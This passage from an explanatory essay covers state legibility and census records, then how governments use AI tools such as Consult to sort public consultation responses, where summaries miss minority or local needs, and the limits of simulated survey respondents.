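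Vietnam also suggests that Scott's third condition should be that the people choosing the targets do not answer to the local population. The United States was a democracy, but Vietnamese villagers had no vote in it.

### The case for being counted

Anoup, the tenant in DeLong's reply to Scott, did not benefit from living out of the emperor's sight. In Cato Unbound, DeLong grants that being out of sight did help Robin Hood, who survived because the sheriff could not see into Sherwood Forest. He calls this a stopgap, since the story ends well only when the true king brings the county back under his law. A state that lacks information about its society cannot curb bandits or local bosses. But DeLong also says that no state, however much information it has, has been very good at restraining its own officials.

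*Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, explains why local elites benefit from poor records. Rulers who could not see what a district produced had to leave it to these elites, giving up revenue and control. With better information, rulers could monitor the elites or replace them with their own agents. That breaks the elites' hold on the district, but the ruler's agents may treat villagers no better.

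In *The Art of Counting the Governed* (2013), Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang measure legibility across many countries by how accurately a census records people's ages. People who need to prove their age to enrol in school, vote or draw a benefit tend to know it, and their documents help them remember it. People who seldom deal with the state are more likely to guess, and they guess round numbers. A census of such a population records too many people aged 30 or 40 and too few aged 31 or 39.

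The Myers index, which they used in a later article, measures this bunching. If *p*_d is the percentage of people whose age ends in the digit *d*, the index is

*M* = ½ Σ |*p*_d − 10|

summed over the ten digits. (Because there are naturally fewer 39-year-olds than 30-year-olds, the percentages are averages over ten overlapping age ranges.) It is 0 if every digit is equally common and 90 if every age ends in the same one. If half the population gave ages ending in 0 and the rest spread themselves evenly over the other nine digits, it would be 40.

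That article, *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017), draws on 370 censuses from between 1960 and 2012. Where recorded ages were more accurate, provinces collected more income tax, and countries had lower infant mortality, higher literacy and more children in primary school. These links held after Lee and Zhang allowed for income, democracy, population density and terrain. The earlier paper also found that civil wars were less likely to start in countries with accurate age records.

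None of this proves that better records cause better services, and Lee and Zhang accept that their results are not causal. Schooling may produce both, since educated people know their ages and are better able to keep their babies alive. *Cognition, Culture, and State Capacity*, a study of nineteenth-century Italy, confirms that age reporting reflects education, and finds that culture and the reach of the state also matter.

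Okunogbe's *Becoming Legible to the State* reports an experiment in Liberia with property tax notices that showed the owner's name and a photograph of the building. The notices raised the share of owners who paid from 2% to over 8%, but only when they also spelled out the penalties for not paying. Without that warning, owners had no reason to expect consequences, so identifying them made little difference.

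Some services are hardly possible without a list of the people they serve. A clinic needs one to find the children who have missed their second dose of a vaccine, and a rescue team needs one to know how many people lived on a flooded street. When Britain introduced a pension for people over seventy in 1909, Ireland had registered births only since 1864, so no applicant there had a birth certificate. Officials searched old census returns for evidence of age. Some applicants argued that they must be old enough because they remembered the Night of the Big Wind, a storm of January 1839. Many of them were poor, and a birth record would have helped them secure a pension of five shillings a week.

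### Who could say no

Scott chose his cases because they failed, so they cannot show how often schemes that meet his conditions succeed. Singapore met most of those conditions. From 1960 its housing board cleared villages and shanty towns and moved the residents into tower blocks, under a government that jailed opponents without trial. Some farmers lost their livelihoods. Yet about four in five residents now live in the board's flats, and most own them. The governing party had to face elections, though uneven ones, and the board has surveyed its residents regularly since 1968.

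Good records do not guarantee a good outcome either. The Dutch population register was among the best in Europe before the Second World War, and it recorded religion. The German occupiers used it to find Jews, and they murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the country, a much larger share than in Belgium or France. Historians count the register among several reasons for the difference. The occupiers had taken over a register that clerks compiled for ordinary administration, under a government that Dutch voters could remove.

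The power to refuse protects people from a bad plan and shows planners that it is bad. In the 1950s colonial officials in the Shire Valley, in what is now Malawi, opened a model settlement with communal farming. Nobody volunteered to live there, so they turned it into a government maize farm with paid workers. The idea was much like Nyerere's, but it did little damage because people could stay away. In Tanzania the army moved people into the villages, so officials could mistake full villages for progress. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* makes a related argument about surveillance: a state needs to see its citizens to tax and protect them, but if it sees too much, it loses the trust and cooperation it depends on.

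Information about failure corrects a policy only if somebody is prepared to treat it as a reason to stop. Nyerere heard about the burned houses and the dry sites. He criticised officials who would not listen to the people, then said it was absurd to call such cases typical, and the operation went on. In Vietnam, quarterly scores fell after bombing, and planners took the lower scores as grounds for more bombing.

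The outcome also depends on how much people must change their lives to fit the record. A pension office can list old people wherever they live, and a vaccination clinic can do the same for children. Even in Tanzania, officials in the Rufiji delta put their villages on the map by drawing lines around the existing houses. This would not have brought piped water to scattered homesteads, and Nyerere was right that services cost more when people live far apart. But it gave the government a list of villages and left the farmers on land they knew how to farm.

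## How does AI turn thousands of public comments into a list of needs?

Farmers in Tanzania could have told the planners which village sites were dry. Many governments now invite such advice through public consultations, in which they publish a proposal and ask anyone interested to comment before ministers decide. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British government runs about 600 consultations a year and that some draw more than 100,000 responses.

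Traditionally, a team of officials or consultants reads a sample of the responses and lists themes, which are labels for recurring points. The team then reads all the responses and notes the themes in each one. This takes months and can cost up to £100,000, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The Incubator, a team of engineers inside the government, built a tool called Consult to do most of the work in hours.

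The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, about how to regulate cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. The government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* records that the consultation received 2,207 responses by February 2025.

### From letters to a ranking

Suppose the government asks the public about a plan to restrict riskier cosmetic procedures to regulated clinics, and a beautician in Shetland replies that her customers would have to take a ferry to the mainland to reach one. Her answer passes through seven steps before it influences a minister.

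| Step | What happened in Scotland | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | People typed answers to six open questions | Officials chose the questions, and members of the public chose whether to answer |
| Generate themes | Consult grouped similar answers to each question and labelled the groups, which produced a long list | The software, as its engineers had set it up |
| Condense | Consult merged the long list into a shorter one, and officials then added, split, merged and reworded themes | The software first, then four officials |
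| Map | A language model matched each answer to themes on the final list | The software, with six officials checking every answer |
| Count | The software added up the answers under each theme | Whoever set the rule that every answer counts the same |
| Rank | The most common themes went to the top | Whoever chose frequency as the measure of importance |
| Brief | Officials wrote up the findings for ministers | Officials chose what to stress, and ministers chose the policy |

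The beautician's point is most likely to be lost when somebody shortens the list. If "travel from remote areas" is on the final list, the model can match her answer to it. If somebody has merged that theme into "harm to small businesses", the minister will learn that beauticians fear for their income, but not that islanders would lose a service.

The officials had good reason to edit the list because they knew what decisions ministers had to make. They split a theme about "all protected characteristics" (traits covered by equality law, such as age and disability) into a separate theme for each one. They also kept some less common themes that they thought were important. One official liked that Consult drew its themes from the responses, since people tend to project their own preconceptions. But officials who can edit the list can also remove themes they find awkward.

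The editing was hard work. At first the officials saw only three sample answers for each theme, and later they asked for and got ten. They could not change the list once they had signed it off, so they felt it had to be perfect.

Ministers had other evidence besides the theme counts. The Scottish Government also held two events for practitioners who were not healthcare professionals, which 71 people attended, and met some of these practitioners separately. A beautician who took part could have explained about the ferry herself.

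### Scoring the tool

To test the mapping, officials looked at each answer alongside the themes Consult had ticked for it and corrected any mistakes. Makinson and colleagues treated the corrected version as right and measured Consult against it using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the officials accepted, and recall is the share of the officials' themes that Consult had found.

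F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Consult assigns themes A and B to an answer, and the reviewer decides the answer should have A, B and C. Both of Consult's themes are right, so precision is 1. Consult found two of the three correct themes, so recall is 2/3. F1 is therefore (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3), which is 0.8.

Consult's average score across all answers was 0.76, and reviewers left its themes unchanged for 60% of them. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chosen themes matched exactly 62% of the time. No tool could score 1, because people often disagree about what a comment is about. By this comparison, Consult came close to a second human reader.

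A missed theme lowers F1 as much as a wrongly added one does. If Consult had ticked A, B and C and the reviewer had removed C, the score would again be 0.8. A missed theme is usually worse for a government trying to find out what people need. Misses were also more common, with reviewers adding themes 1,671 times and removing them 763 times.

The reviewers also started from Consult's answer, and half the time they moved on within 23 seconds. People tend to stay close to a suggested answer, a habit psychologists call anchoring. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) suggests how much this could matter. It reports two tests of a tool the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The tool scored 0.75 against people who had coded the answers without seeing its work, and 0.93 when people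 corrected its work. The two tests used different questions, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap, but Consult would probably have scored below 0.76 against reviewers who started from a blank form.

Makinson and colleagues put more weight on the ranking of themes than on exact counts, because they thought policymakers cared more about which points were most common. The average theme moved by between 0.4 and 1.25 places, depending on the question. For the question they chose as an illustration, they report that the top three themes stayed the same, but their order changed. A minister who asked for the most common point would have been given theme A based on Consult's counts (318 for A, 277 for B) and theme B based on the reviewing officials' counts (250 for A, 329 for B).

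Consult's errors did not cancel out over hundreds of answers, as random errors mostly would have, because it repeatedly assigned theme A where reviewers did not and repeatedly missed theme B. In two other questions, one theme out of sixteen moved five places. The swap at the top probably mattered little in practice, since a sensible minister would read about both themes and the reviewers had corrected the count, but it would matter more in a consultation where nobody checked.

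### Reasons that were not on the list

Both Consult and the reviewers could mark an answer "Other" if it gave a reason that no theme covered, or "No Reason Given" if it gave no reason. The reviewers used "Other" 793 times, for 14% of answers, while Consult used it 47 times. Consult used "No Reason Given" more often than the reviewers did, 1,086 times to 723.

In 32% of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". In these roughly 240 answers, the tool had found no reason and a person found one that was missing from the list. If the beautician's answer had been among them, Consult would have recorded her as objecting to the proposal without explaining why. This is worse than labelling her answer "Other", because an official looking for new concerns might read the answers labelled "Other" but has little cause to read those labelled "No Reason Given".

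Not all 793 were needs missing from the list. Reviewers said they sometimes used "Other" for negative comments that had no category of their own, and sometimes used it because they had overlooked a theme already on the list. Makinson and colleagues did not count how often each happened.

When the reviewers went back to the answers they had marked "Other", they felt that Consult's original long list had covered most of them. Those themes were lost when the software and the officials shortened the list. The evaluation does not separate the software's cuts from the officials', but the officials took some of the blame and advised other departments to trust the first list more and alter it less. This evidence rests on their recollections, but it suggests that better reading by the model would not have been enough, because the model could not match an answer to a theme that had been cut from the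 list.

The same problem gets worse when software writes the list without human help. Francis and colleagues (2024), whose work the Department for Transport cites, had language models generate the themes and map responses to them, then compared the results with people's. The best F1 score was 0.45, because each theme a model missed at the start caused further errors in the mapping.

### After the Scottish pilot

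In May 2025 the UK government announced in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that Consult had produced results "nearly identical" to those of officials. It estimated the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million, and said departments would soon use it on major consultations without checking every response.

A later test, much larger than the Scottish one, used answers to the Department for Work and Pensions' consultation on its Pathways to Work reforms to disability benefits, where a missed point could affect someone's income. In this test, 125 people checked Consult's mapping of 87,738 answers. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.816 between Consult and a single reviewer and 0.710 between two reviewers, and concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each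 other.

That comparison is biased in the tool's favour, because all the reviewers had started from Consult's ticks, and two people who correct the same draft independently will tend to end up further from each other than either is from the draft. Officials had also given more feedback on the themes between the round with two reviewers and the round with one.

The scores can be unstable. One question asked what losing Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, would do to the respondent's life. On answers sent in through a campaign website, two reviewers scored only about 0.48 against each other, and Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against them. In the next round, with one reviewer per answer, Consult's score rose to 0.86. Such a large change suggests the score depends heavily on how the reviewers work as well as on how well the tool performs.

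The list of themes seems to have been more complete than in Scotland. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of answers, and almost equally often for people with and without a disability. But that is still about 3,200 answers, and this time the evaluators did not give Consult that option, so only the human reviewers could report a gap in the list. If a department stops having people check the answers, none will be marked "None of the above", however many needs the list omits. The evaluators' test of rankings also left out any theme found in fewer than 5% of answers, so the reassuring result applies only to common themes.

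Consult's second live evaluation, before the one on benefits, was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* puts the cost of sorting more than 50,000 responses at £240, with two hours of computing and 22 hours of expert checking. It adds that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These percentages are not comparable, because Consult had two chances to match. If the matches were independent, a tool that matched each group 59% of the time would match at least one of them 83% of the time. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. They were 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult against the two groups, and 0.74 for the groups against each other.

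Most of those responses came from organised campaigns. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 in total, of which only 1,605 arrived through the official website. The commission's experts individually read the long submissions from companies, regulators and charities, so these got closer attention than the answers members of the public wrote in a box.

The Commission's report also has an example of theme analysis showing what people who chose "Other" wanted. The Commission asked people to choose the most important outcome for the water system, and "Other" was the second most popular choice. With Consult's help, staff sorted the 361 written answers, and the most common theme, at 19%, was nationalisation, which officials had not listed as an option on the form. However, the government had already ruled out nationalisation, so counting the demand did not put it on the agenda.

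The Department for Transport has used its own tool more widely, analysing 200,000 responses with it by late 2025. The department estimates that the tool saves 50 to 70% of the time and cost of handling a medium-sized consultation. Several language models assign themes to each answer, and the tool keeps a theme only if most of the models agree. It also keeps a separate list of rare points that might matter for policy. Officials must read a random sample of responses before they approve the themes, but they do not have to check which themes the tool assigned to each answer, because the department thinks their time is better spent on the list.

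Its results support that choice. Working alone, the tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people found in the same material. About half of the themes it proposed matched nothing on the human lists. Some of those may have been real points that people missed or thought minor, and the model may have made up others. The department also tells its analysts to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt". People choose whether to respond, so the percentage describes only those who did, and readers may mistake a precise figure for a poll result.

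Other public bodies in Britain use simpler versions of this process. Analysts of the Big Listen, a consultation by England's schools inspectorate, had a language model propose themes and checked each against the 20 most similar sentences, but did not match every response to a theme. For a 2023 consultation on smoking, health department officials excluded the 77% of almost 120,000 responses that they classed as the work of bots, then analysed the rest using software and their own reading (Bowthorpe, 2026, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*).

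Countries other than Britain also use software of this kind. In 2019 the French government held a national debate after the *gilets jaunes* protests, and a polling company used text-analysis software to sort the written answers. Taiwan has used Pol.is, which asks people to vote on each other's statements and groups those who vote alike, so participants both make the points and show who shares them. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a European product that transcribes small-group discussions and identifies their themes while people are still in the room. Participants can then correct its account of what they said, which people who fill in an online form cannot do.

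Consult has spread more slowly than ministers expected. In September 2026 the Incubator was still testing it on a few live consultations and taking no new ones, with a wider release planned for 2027.

### Four ways to read the same documents

A department that wants to use AI on its documents also has to choose a method. In *Governing the evidence base* (2026), Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle compared four methods on 63 United Nations policy documents about AI. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes their findings.

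Five experts read the documents by hand. A statistical topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together, produced 14 rough topics at little cost, but no quotations to support them. A customised version of GPT-4, working in a chat window from written instructions, produced 713 codes, or short labels for single passages, each with a quotation. The researchers grouped these codes into 12 themes. A script sent each document to GPT separately and returned 473 codes and 57 overlapping themes. The researchers reduced these themes to nine in two further rounds, using criteria they wrote themselves.

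All four methods found the same broad subjects, such as human rights, security and international cooperation. The experts also caught unstated assumptions and connections in the documents that the models missed. The chat method gave the best balance of depth and scope, though it sometimes ignored instructions or produced spurious results. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, because each trades speed and cost against depth and control. They want a named official to choose the method and take responsibility for it.

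Some of these differences will already have shrunk, because the researchers used a 2024 model that could not process very long documents, and current models are far more capable. UN documents are also polished official prose, unlike comments typed into a form. But the cut from 57 themes to nine did not depend on how well the model processed the text, and Turobov and Coyle argue that whoever writes the rules for merging themes decides which themes exist.

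If reviewers put 14% of answers under "Other", the list of themes is probably missing something. But no such warning appears when two different needs share a label. If the final list has only "harm to small businesses", Consult will put the Shetland beautician's answer there, a reviewer will agree, and the answer will score a perfect 1. An official who has never thought about the ferry will probably merge travel with harm to small businesses, whereas knowing that a nurse could fly in to hold a monthly clinic in Lerwick would be a reason to keep travel as a separate theme.

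## Which views and needs do AI summaries and simulated respondents leave out?

A summary can include a need in its list of themes and still rank it too low to be noticed. Suppose a government consults the whole country on flood defences and receives 10,000 responses. One valley sends 200 of them, and 150 of those say that in heavy rain, water leaves the river above the village, runs down a farm track and cuts off the only road. This flood path appears in 1.5% of all responses and 75% of the valley's. A national ranking would put it far below a widespread concern such as insurance premiums, while a ranking for the valley alone would put it first.

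This can happen even if the software reads every response correctly. If all 200 people in the valley had mentioned the track, they would have made up only 2% of the total, and Consult's evaluators excluded themes below 5% from their ranking test. An official who reads a random 100 responses has about a one in five chance of missing the flood path. Otherwise she will probably see it once or twice, and may take it for a private grievance.

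For *In your own words* (2026), researchers used software to find themes in people's written descriptions of their race, gender and sexual orientation, then read 100 responses on each subject themselves. Most of the recurring points the software missed came up in 1 to 10% of responses. The researchers had limited the software to 32 themes, which left little room for rare ones.

Giving a rare view little space is sometimes right. *WARP* (2026), a paper on representing the opinions of a population, instructs its judging model to treat a summary as misleading if it gives a 10% minority and a 70% majority equal weight. That makes sense for preferences. If 150 people want to abolish the flood levy and everyone else wants to keep it, the minister should know the proportions. But the flood path is a fact about where water goes, and it is just as true if only two people report it. Ranking by frequency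 treats preferences and facts alike. Even a strictly proportional summary with room for ten points would give the flood path only 0.15 of a point.

### How well summaries cover minority views

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions that Americans wrote on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Language models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own view on one question, read a summary and rated it from 1 to 5 in four respects. One of these was coverage, or how far the content of a person's statement appears in the summary. (The paper calls it representativeness.)

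Comparing 18 models would have taken far too many human readings, so the researchers trained a small model on the ratings to act as a judge. It scored each summary from 0 to 1 against every opinion that had gone into the summary. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge. The judge is therefore a rough guide to how well a summary covers any one person's opinion, but it is more useful for averages over hundreds of people.

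To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and an open one about how AI changes people's lives. Under the first of their two definitions, people held a minority view if they said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries covered these people less well than the rest, with a gap of up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

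For the second definition, they looked for unusual content. Software turned each response into a list of 384 numbers, so that responses with similar meanings had similar numbers and lay close together. The researchers grouped the responses by stance or topic, and within each group they calculated a local outlier factor for every response *x*:

LOF(*x*) = average of density(*y*) / density(*x*), over the 20 responses *y* nearest to *x*

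The density of a response is high when its nearest neighbours are close to it. A factor near 1 means that a response is about as closely surrounded as its neighbours are, while a factor of 3 means that the neighbours are packed three times as tightly. The researchers counted the tenth of responses with the highest factors as the minority. For most models, these responses also had lower coverage, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002 for randomly chosen groups of the same size, so group size does not explain the lower coverage.

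Fewer than a tenth of the people who met at least one of the two definitions met both. One person who thought their view was unusual had written, like many others, that more data was needed to know whether tariffs would help. Another made the very rare argument that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, but did not see it as a minority opinion. People had to guess what most Americans thought without seeing the other responses.

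A gap of 0.08 equals about two thirds of a point on the 1-to-5 rating, and 0.03 about a quarter of a point, because the researchers had compressed a scale running from −1 to 7 into the range from 0 to 1. The overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07. The loss is therefore modest for a typical person in the minority. But an average gap of 0.03 could also arise if the summaries covered nine in ten unusual opinions as well as everyone else's and scored 0.3 lower on the tenth, which would leave that person largely out. The judge may also mark unusual statements lower than a human reader would, in which case part of the gap comes from the judge and not from the summaries.

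Neither definition would reliably pick out the valley. Its residents may not feel unusual, because they know the people around them agree with them. Their 150 responses would also resemble each other, so each would have 20 close neighbours and a local outlier factor near 1. To test for a view that is rare nationally but common in one place, researchers would need to record where people live and compare coverage by place.

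Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, from 10 up to about 100, and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger sets. Part of the reason may be that a short summary has no room for everyone's opinion, in which case a human author would reach a limit too. The researchers compared the models with each other and not with officials, so the result does not show whether people would reach such a limit.

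The models in DeliberationBank, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are now more than a year old. Later work on related tasks gives some reason to doubt that better models alone will close the gap. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested the political balance of news summaries and found no consistent advantage for larger models, although the ones it tested were not new either. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) includes an audit of a summary of public statements. The summary seemed to unevenly represent six topics, including transport and public health.

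*Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026) compares how people and models analysed research on robots and vulnerable groups, and finds that they disagreed systematically. Models tended to paraphrase, and could turn one person's experience into a statement about a whole category of people. Counting themes would not reveal this loss of detail. In the valley, "water comes down the farm track" might become "rural residents worry about flooding". The theme would be correct, but an engineer could not use it to decide where to dig a ditch.

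### Asking a model what the public would say

A summary can cover only the people who wrote in, and often very few do. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined national consultations on AI in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Academics sent 42 of the Colombian responses, and only one response was classed as coming from an individual. Simulated respondents, language models that answer as if they were members of the public, are a tempting way to fill such gaps.

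Before making a rule, a US federal agency must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the significant ones. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026 across 44 agencies. They used language models to split the comments into claims and match each claim to the provision it addressed. The comments influence the rules. When agencies added a provision to a final rule, they took wording directly from 26% of the comments that matched it.

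Spangher and colleagues tested five models on 558 rulemakings, in which human commenters had made 43,371 distinct claims. They gave the models the proposed rules and asked how each should change. Between 18 and 30% of the models' claims matched something a real commenter had said. More than half were new points on subjects that commenters had raised. Some of those points may be worth an agency's attention, but they are not evidence of what the public thinks.

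The kinds of argument differed even more. Claims about procedure made up 60.3% of GPT-5 mini's claims, compared with 15.7% of the human ones. Arguments about values made up 4.5% of the model's claims and 26.6% of the human ones, while claims from experience made up 0.8% and 5.8%. Training the model to produce more claims from experience would not help, because it would be making up the experiences.

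People also opposed proposals outright more often than the models did, in 30.4% of claims compared with 5.1%. They commented on 46% of the provisions in a typical proposal and concentrated on a few of those, while the models spread their claims over 78 to 99%. An agency that relied on the models would not learn which clause troubled people.

When a model and a human commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government bodies or industry and least often with labour unions. GPT-5 mini agreed with government commenters 65% of the time and with unions 48%. Spangher and colleagues note that the unions' positions were also unpopular with other human commenters, though less so than with the models. Three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'.

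The researchers then told the models to write as a particular kind of commenter, such as a union. The models often took a different stance but made much the same arguments. The share of their claims that matched a real one rose by at most 2.2 percentage points. Giving GPT-5 facts taken from comments on other rules helped more, raising its share from 18.1% to 24.7%. It apparently lacked information about what these groups care about, which telling it to speak for them could not supply. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the legal language of a proposed rule also leads a model to write like lawyers and officials, but they did not test this.

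In the basic test, the models were not given the public's comments on the rule. A model that summarises real comments is given people's experiences and could report them. The result is therefore a reason for caution about replacing a consultation with a model, but it is weaker evidence about using a model to read the responses.

Newer models also tend to make the same arguments as each other. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, gave five leading models 195 questions that the *New York Times* had put to invited writers. Within a debate, 65.3% of the writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene in moderation. One of the nine writers instead discussed purification rituals as a search for the sacred.

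Asking the models for variety helped. With that instruction, the five models together produced 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made. Models would therefore be good for brainstorming objections but a poor substitute for asking people, since a government that relied on them would catch nearly all the common objections and miss about a third of the rarest.

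### Flattened groups

Spangher and colleagues asked models to speak for organised interests. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) studies models asked to speak for people of a given race, gender, age or disability. It compares four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities. Some participants answered for their own group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

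When models were prompted to answer as non-binary people or people with impaired vision, their answers often sounded more like outsiders' imitations than like members of the group. Prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, one model answered that it could not see the border. Wang and colleagues think this happens because writers seldom state their own identity, so text that names a group may well come from outsiders. Using a name that suggested a Black man or woman in the prompt, instead of stating the person's race, usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black men and women.

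The models also flattened groups, giving answers that varied less than people's did. When the researchers sorted the answers into five options, 100 answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three. They tried raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes its word choice more random, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

Wang and colleagues blame the way developers train models to predict text, which they say rewards the likeliest answer. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose 70% of a group would answer A and 30% would answer B. If a model gives A the probability *q*, the average penalty in the usual form of training is

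−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *q* is 0.7, so a perfectly trained model would answer B three times in ten. Much of the flattening may come from later training, in which developers teach a chatbot to give answers that people approve of. Later training is probably not the whole cause either, because a model whose developers had filtered out moralising examples also gave answers that were too uniform. The cause matters because developers can change how they train a chatbot more easily than they can make up for text that small groups never wrote.

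Those four models date from 2023, but the problem has persisted. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,271 people in and around Baltimore by giving GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, each person's background and answers to 258 survey questions. They registered the model's predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had asked those questions, so it could not have memorised the results. Its answers still varied too little. Their average variance was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real residents' answers.

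The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, and was better still at predicting which ones residents of the city and the surrounding county would answer differently (0.88). Its mistakes often concerned ordinary local habits. It predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past day, when 37.5% had. It predicted that Black residents would keep windows open for a much shorter time than White residents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. It also failed to predict that people in the city kept them open longer than people in the county. Bafna and colleagues suggest that access to air conditioning, which would matter to a council planning for heatwaves, may explain some of this.

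People in small groups may fare worse than these averages suggest. *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of simulated respondents, notes that the audit left out many comparisons involving small groups and combinations of identities, so it may understate how much models flatten them. Models can also underrepresent a specific demand made by a minority. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. A request to delete the data appeared in 29.6% of the human answers and 11.1% of the model answers. The typical model answer covered four themes and the typical human answer one, so software that counted themes would have rated the model answers as richer.

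### When simulated answers help

The best evidence for simulated respondents on this question comes from Brazil. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports work with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo on an online experiment during the 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes and chose the one they preferred. The data contain 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 policies. Each policy was scored by its win rate, the proportion of times people chose it when it was shown.

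The researchers treated these 267 people as the whole population and tried to estimate its win rates from a small sample. They trained six language models on the sample's choices and personal details, such as age, education and politics. The models then predicted the choices of a fifth of the remaining participants from their personal details alone. With a 5% sample, or about 13 people, the real answers alone accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates, and adding the predictions raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

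The models' predictions also reflected more than party loyalty. They were usually more accurate than a rule that assumed each person would choose the policies of the candidate closest to their politics, and they beat chance even when both policies came from the same candidate. But all six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for graduates than for people without a degree. The extra answers would therefore improve the overall estimate while representing some people better than others.

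Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, offer a way to see why the gain shrank as the sample grew. They express a model's accuracy as the number of random people whose answers would be equally accurate on average:

*r* = *V* / *G*

A model's estimate is as accurate as one from *r* = *V*/*G* randomly chosen people, where *V* is the average variance of one person's answer and *G* is the model's average squared error. If officials combine the model with *n* real respondents and weight them correctly, the estimate is as good as one from *n* + *r* people. Across 961 questions from older surveys, the best of 16 models was equivalent to 23 people. On a question that divides the public 60 to 40, a random sample of 23 would typically be wrong by about 10 percentage points.

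A model worth 23 people would nearly triple a sample of 13, but would add only 2% to a sample of 1,000. The Brazilian researchers used older models trained for the task, which may have been worth a different number of people, but they too would add proportionally less to a larger sample. Bang and colleagues' models were also worth less for populations that write less online. In surveys from Africa and Latin America, even the best was worth at most 17 people. On 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, too recent to be in any model's training data, the models were worth between 7 and 49 people, partly because those polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe.

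Using several models hardly helped. All 16 together were as informative as 25 human respondents, because the models made many of the same mistakes. When the best model was wrong by more than five percentage points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. An official who takes agreement between two models as confirmation could easily be misled.

Giving the model real answers helped much more, including for groups within a population. In weekly American polls, the best model on its own was as useful as polling 27 members of a group, such as an age band or a party's voters. When Bang and colleagues gave it the public's overall answers to the question, it was as useful as polling 163. This is a strong result for officials who have a good national poll but few respondents in each group. However, pollsters have described these groups for decades, and models are trained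 on far less text about the residents of one valley.

Officials can also use real answers to correct a model's errors. They subtract the error that the model makes on people they have interviewed:

corrected estimate = model's average for everyone − (model's average for interviewees − interviewees' real average)

Suppose a model predicts that 60% of a county's residents support a flood wall. The council interviews 200 of them, and 45% say yes, while the model predicted 58% for this group. Subtracting that 13-point error from the county prediction gives a corrected figure of 47%. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) argues that simulated answers cannot support conclusions about a population without such a correction. According to *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), the correction adds noise if the model's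 predictions barely correlate with people's real answers.

The correction also depends on whom the council interviews. If 2% of the county's residents live in the valley, a random sample of 200 will include about four people from there, so nearly all of the 13 points reflect the model's errors about people elsewhere. If the model is wrong about the valley in a different way, the county figure may be right while the valley's is badly wrong. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of this research, therefore recommends evaluating small groups separately.

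The Brazilian result is therefore most likely to apply elsewhere when officials have a small sample of real people from the population they care about, need an overall estimate, and already know the options. The last condition is the hardest to meet in a consultation. The Brazilian volunteers chose among policies that politicians had already written, so the experiment could not reveal a need that was missing from both programmes. Given that somebody lives in a valley, a model may well predict strong support for flood defences, but it will have no information about the farm track unless a resident has written about it.

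## What is lost when an AI score stands in for need?

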